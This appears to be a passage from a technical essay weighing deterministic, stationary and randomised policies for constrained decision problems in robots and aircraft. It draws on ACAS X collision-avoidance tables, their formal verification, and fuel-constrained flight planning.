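With one limit on expected cost, an optimal policy needs only the storage in the second row. The extra 6 bytes hold the cell number, the second action and a probability. Requiring a deterministic policy therefore saves 6 bytes, while requiring a stationary one cuts storage by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Even the last table would fit easily on a computer that already stores maps and camera images, though not on a small microcontroller.

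A rule with memory can often be stored in less space than its full table. Suppose each cell has one action for low accumulated cost and another for high cost. The robot then stores two actions and a threshold per cell, which takes 800 bytes in total instead of the full table's 150,000.

A planner that knows the model in advance can compute a policy offline, whether or not the policy is deterministic or stationary. On the 400-cell map, Ahmadi and colleagues' linear program for expected cost took 1.6 seconds on a laptop, and their programs for EVaR and CVaR took 6.6 and 10.5 seconds. Requiring a deterministic policy can make the offline computation harder. Ahmadi and colleagues also describe spacecraft mission teams that plan offline without stationary rules, writing detailed sequences of commands that depend on the time and on events.

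### A collision-avoidance table with memory

Aircraft designers have built fixed tables on a much larger scale. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of nearby aircraft and advise how to avoid them. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) explains that its designers model an encounter as an MDP. The model penalizes near collisions heavily and advisories less heavily, since advisories disturb the pilot. Solving it produces a table of scores for the possible advisories. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, engineers encode this table in advance and load it into the aircraft's electronics, and the software then estimates the state every second.

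NASA's Ikhana aircraft carried ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, in a successful flight test in 2014. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, describes the ACAS Xu table, which covers 120 million states and five actions: fly on, or turn left or right at one of two rates. The table takes more than 2 GB, even after the designers shrank it by a factor of 180.

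A deterministic stationary policy for those states would need only 3 bits per state, or 45 MB. The larger table of scores is useful because the sensors are imperfect. The software considers several states the aircraft might be in, weights each action's scores by how likely those states are, and picks the action with the best total. If not turning is best in the most likely state but would lead to a collision in a less likely one, the software can use the scores to decide whether to turn, which it could not do with a table of actions alone.

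ACAS X is good evidence that a fixed table can work on an aircraft. Its designers penalized advisories instead of setting a budget for them, and an MDP without a budget already has a deterministic optimal policy. Requiring determinism therefore loses no performance here, so ACAS X is not evidence that determinism is worth such a loss.

The seven state variables in the ACAS Xu table also include the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, which serves as memory. Jeannin and colleagues explain that a system should not switch quickly between "climb" and "descend", because that could confuse a pilot under stress. A rule based only on positions and speeds cannot account for what the pilot has just heard. The policy is stationary only because the designers added the previous advisory to the state.

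Tracking 1,000 levels of accumulated cost would expand the 45 MB table of actions to 45 GB. Julian and colleagues instead compressed the scores by training a neural network with about 600,000 parameters, which takes a thousandth of the space. The network performed slightly better than the table in their simulated encounters, although it matched the table's advice on turns only 90–94% of the time. But they warn of "significant certification concerns" with neural networks. The network's policy is also deterministic, but engineers can't check it by reading entries, as they can with a table.

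### Testing and accountability

Jeannin and colleagues checked the table for airliners at all of its 648,591,384,375 grid points. They proved which advisories prevent a near collision if both aircraft fly straight and the pilot follows the advice, then compared the table with these proofs. If the pilot responds after 3 seconds, 97.7% of the points have either a safe advisory or no safe alternative. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the designers could have chosen a better advisory for straight flight.

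In one case where the pilot responded immediately, the advisory "do not climb" led to a near collision about 20 seconds later, although the aircraft would have passed safely without it. The developers found that the table's estimates of the time to the encounter were poor and began to improve that part of the system. Some of the other cases are not real dangers, because the check assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while ACAS X would often correct it.

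A randomised table could be checked in the same way. Every action that the system might draw has to be safe, whatever its probability, so two possible actions at every point would double the work. An optimal policy with one budget would add only one action to check. Memory adds much more work, because the table distinguishes 33 situations according to the current advisory and whether the pilot seems to be following it. Without these distinctions, Jeannin and colleagues would have had fewer than 20 billion points to check.

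Determinism helps testing more when engineers can only watch the robot. If a randomized policy draws a faulty action on 1% of visits to a cell, they need about 300 visits for a 95% chance of seeing it. If they can control the random number generator, they can force each action in turn. Whether the policy is deterministic or randomized, they would still need repeated runs to see the effects of wheel slip.

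Probabilities of failure are equally easy to calculate for both. Teichteil-Königsbuch points out that an MDP with a fixed policy is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with known probabilities, and that software can check its properties automatically. For a stationary randomised policy, the chain's probabilities are

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a),$$

and it has no more states than the chain of a deterministic policy. A policy that changes over 100 time steps needs 100 copies of each state.

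Checking the full table may not cover the whole policy. ACAS X also adjusts the scores in flight to account for nearness to the ground and coordination with other aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues left these adjustments out of their check, partly because including them would have made it several orders of magnitude larger.

After an accident, an investigator needs to know why the robot acted as it did. Schmalz and Trevizan list accountability among the reasons for deterministic policies. But if a robot with a random policy records its draws, the investigator can replay its decisions exactly. Recording the draws doesn't address objections to making the decision at random. Schmalz and Trevizan also mention ethical problems with random decisions in medicine, where two patients with the same condition could get different treatments only because of a random draw.

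Predictability also depends on who is trying to predict the robot. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Other drivers would dislike this, but a deterministic policy wouldn't necessarily make the car predictable to them, because they don't have its table of states and actions. A deterministic car might also change lanes abruptly when a small change in a sensor reading moves it into a different state. A designer who wants smooth driving should penalize lane changes.

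### Coordination between robots

Schmalz and Trevizan credit the argument about coordination to Dolgov and Durfee. In their own abstract, Dolgov and Durfee give a different reason for restricting the search to deterministic stationary policies: it makes problems with several discount factors feasible to solve.

Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and each must climb or descend. If the pilots independently toss fair coins, they choose the same direction half the time, but if they follow the same deterministic rule and the situation looks the same from both cockpits, they always do. To reliably choose opposite directions, they need shared information that tells the aircraft apart, such as registration numbers and a rule that the aircraft with the lower number climbs. A shared random draw that assigns one aircraft to climb and the other to descend would work just as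 well. When both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system, their pilots can receive coordinated advisories.

Deterministic policies are useful when robots cannot communicate but know each other's policies and states, because each robot can then work out what the others will do. If the robots randomized their actions independently, each would know only the probabilities of the others' actions.

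### Aviation rules and the price of a fixed flight plan

The claim that aviation rules exclude randomised policies comes from *Optimal and Heuristic Approaches for Constrained Flight Planning under Weather Uncertainty* (2020), by Geißer, Povéda and colleagues at the Australian National University and Airbus. They write that current regulations do not allow such policies, but they name no regulation. Elsewhere they say only that the industry does not use randomised policies yet and that deterministic ones are "currently viewed as more acceptable" where safety is critical. Schmalz and Trevizan cite the paper for the weaker claim that regulations "may not permit" randomised policies.

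This is decent evidence about industry practice but weak evidence of a legal ban. A designer would have to ask the regulator which decisions a rule covers. If the rule only requires one definite plan for each flight, an airline could choose that plan at random before filing it. Geißer and colleagues expect randomised policies to become realistic once airline operations are fully autonomous.

Their experiments also measure how much extra fuel a fixed policy uses. They planned flights between nine pairs of cities using weather forecasts for three days, which gave 27 problems. Each flight's average arrival time had to fall within a set window. Their planner found the best mix of deterministic policies, then picked one of the policies it had generated during the search.

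In nine of the 27 problems, mostly long flights, the mix would have used over 2 tons less fuel than the fixed policy. The difference was below 20 kg in nine others, and 200–300 kg in the remaining problems where the fixed policy met the limits. When the limit was instead on the distance flown through storm areas, the difference was usually below a ton and at most 2.7 tons.

These figures may overstate the loss from requiring a deterministic policy, because the planner did not search for the best one. Some of the fixed policies also missed the arrival window, usually by less than 20 seconds, but by 101 seconds on one flight from Dubai to Houston. Flights planned with a simpler method always arrived on time but used up to 5 tons of extra fuel.

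### Wear on motors and gears

A policy that adds noise to every motor command could wear out the hardware. In the motor example with a noise level of 0.5, consecutive commands typically differ by about 0.7 even when the intended current stays the same. The learned controllers discussed earlier ran only in simulation, so those tests do not show how much such jitter damages a real gearbox.

This is an argument against adding noise to every command. It doesn't apply to a rover that chooses at random between two routes at one junction, because the same motor controller drives it down either route.

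A fixed rule can also cause wear. If a thermostat turns a heater on below 20 degrees and off above 20, small fluctuations make it switch repeatedly. To reduce this wear, engineers usually set two thresholds, such as on below 19 and off above 21. Between them, the thermostat leaves the heater in its current state, so it has to store whether the heater is on.

### What an average limit means for one mission

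In the three-speed example, every trip under the optimal mix breaks one of the limits. For a robot that makes only one trip, this is a serious objection to the mix.

When outcomes are random, a deterministic policy can meet a limit on average and still exceed it on individual runs. On the sandy slope, where each attempt uses 10 units of energy, always climbing is a deterministic stationary policy that exactly meets an average limit of 20 units. But it uses more than 20 units in a quarter of runs and more than 40 in one run out of 16. Schmalz and Trevizan make the same point in a footnote. In the medium-speed example, every trip stays within the limits only because the costs are fixed.

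The robot's path can also vary under a deterministic policy. If each move has a 10% chance of slipping, a rover completes 20 moves without a slip in only 12% of runs. Using one coin toss to choose between two acceptable routes adds little to this uncertainty.

A designer who needs a guarantee for a single mission should therefore use a limit that must hold at every step. McMahan and Zhu showed that, under such a limit, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic and tracks the accumulated cost. Such limits can be too strict, however. Geißer and colleagues give the example of a transcontinental flight, where an aircraft would need more fuel than its tanks hold to be certain of having enough in the extremely rare case of strong headwinds all the way.

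Limits on an average make more sense for many missions together than for a single mission. Geißer and colleagues suggest using them for condensation trails, whose effect on the climate depends on their total over many flights. Even then, assigning speeds directly works better than having each vehicle choose at random. An operator who assigns exactly 60 of 100 vehicles to go slow and 40 to go fast meets the limit every time. If each vehicle instead goes slow independently with probability 0.6, their actual average time exceeds the limit with a probability of about 46%, though usually by little.

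### Drawing the policy before launch

Most of the practical objections to randomising concern randomising during the run. The operator can avoid them by drawing one deterministic policy at random before launch, which gives the same expected costs as the best policy that randomises during the run. With one budget, the draw is between at most two policies, and the planner of Geißer and colleagues computes such a mix directly. Engineers can test both policies, load the one drawn and record the draw. The robot then carries an ordinary 150-byte table, and an investigator can see which policy it followed.

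Drawing a whole policy also avoids having to convert the draw into a coin toss at every visit, a conversion that is easy to get wrong. In slides about their work, Schmalz and Trevizan give an example with a limit of 1 on expected damage. A safe action reaches the goal half of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A risky action also reaches the goal half of the time, but otherwise leads to a place that the agent can leave only by taking damage of 4. Always choosing the safe action causes no damage, and always choosing the risky one causes 2 on average, so an even draw between these two policies causes 1 on average, which meets the limit.

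The slides, however, give each action a probability of 0.5. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every visit reaches the risky place a third of the time, with an expected damage of 1.33. It should instead choose the safe action with probability 2/3, as the linear program in the same slides implies.

Geißer and colleagues make a similar mistake when they turn their mix of policies into a single randomised policy by averaging the policies' actions at each state. This can be wrong even if no flight returns to the same state, because the policies may visit a state with different probabilities. For example, if only one of two policies ever goes through a certain waypoint, the other policy's action there should have no weight.

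The advance draw has a drawback that is harder to see with the coin. Someone who reviews each plan before launch would reject both "always slow" and "always fast". If they redraw until they get an acceptable policy, the calculated averages no longer hold. An advance draw is therefore useful only if the operator accepts a limit on the average over many missions.

### Robots that replan

A fixed table is correct only for the model used to compute it. If the rover's camera reveals a new obstacle, or a wheel starts to slip more often, the rover may go the wrong way by following the table. Many robots could compute a new plan, and Ahmadi and colleagues' computation times of 1.6 to 10.5 seconds suggest that this is feasible for a small map, at least on a laptop processor.

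Replanning removes much of the advantage of a stationary policy, because the robot may use each policy table for only a few moves. The robot's behaviour over the whole run is also not stationary, because it can take different actions in the same cell before and after an update, even if each plan assigns one action to each cell.

Replanning also changes what a budget limits. The drilling rover has 100 units of energy, uses 40 or 80 on the drive with equal probability, and needs 50 to drill. If it plans again at the site, it can limit its expected use from then on to the 60 or 20 units it has left.

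| Plan at the site | Chance of drilling | Chance of running out of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original plan and drill with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Replan, with randomising allowed | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Replan with a deterministic policy | 0.5 | 0 |

After an easy drive, 60 units are left and the rover can always drill. After a hard one, only 20 are left, so it can drill with probability 0.4. The original plan used spare energy from easy drives to offset drilling after hard ones, which the new limit doesn't allow. If the new plan must be deterministic, the rover drills only after an easy drive, which is also the best rule for a real battery. Replanning in effect makes the decision to drill depend on how much energy the drive used, which the rover's original table did not record.

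The case for a fixed table is strongest when there is no time to replan. ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second. Geißer and colleagues' planner took about 120 seconds for the first search on a typical short flight. Later searches took about 5 seconds because they could reuse earlier calculations of fuel and flight time, but a new weather forecast would make many of those calculations out of date.
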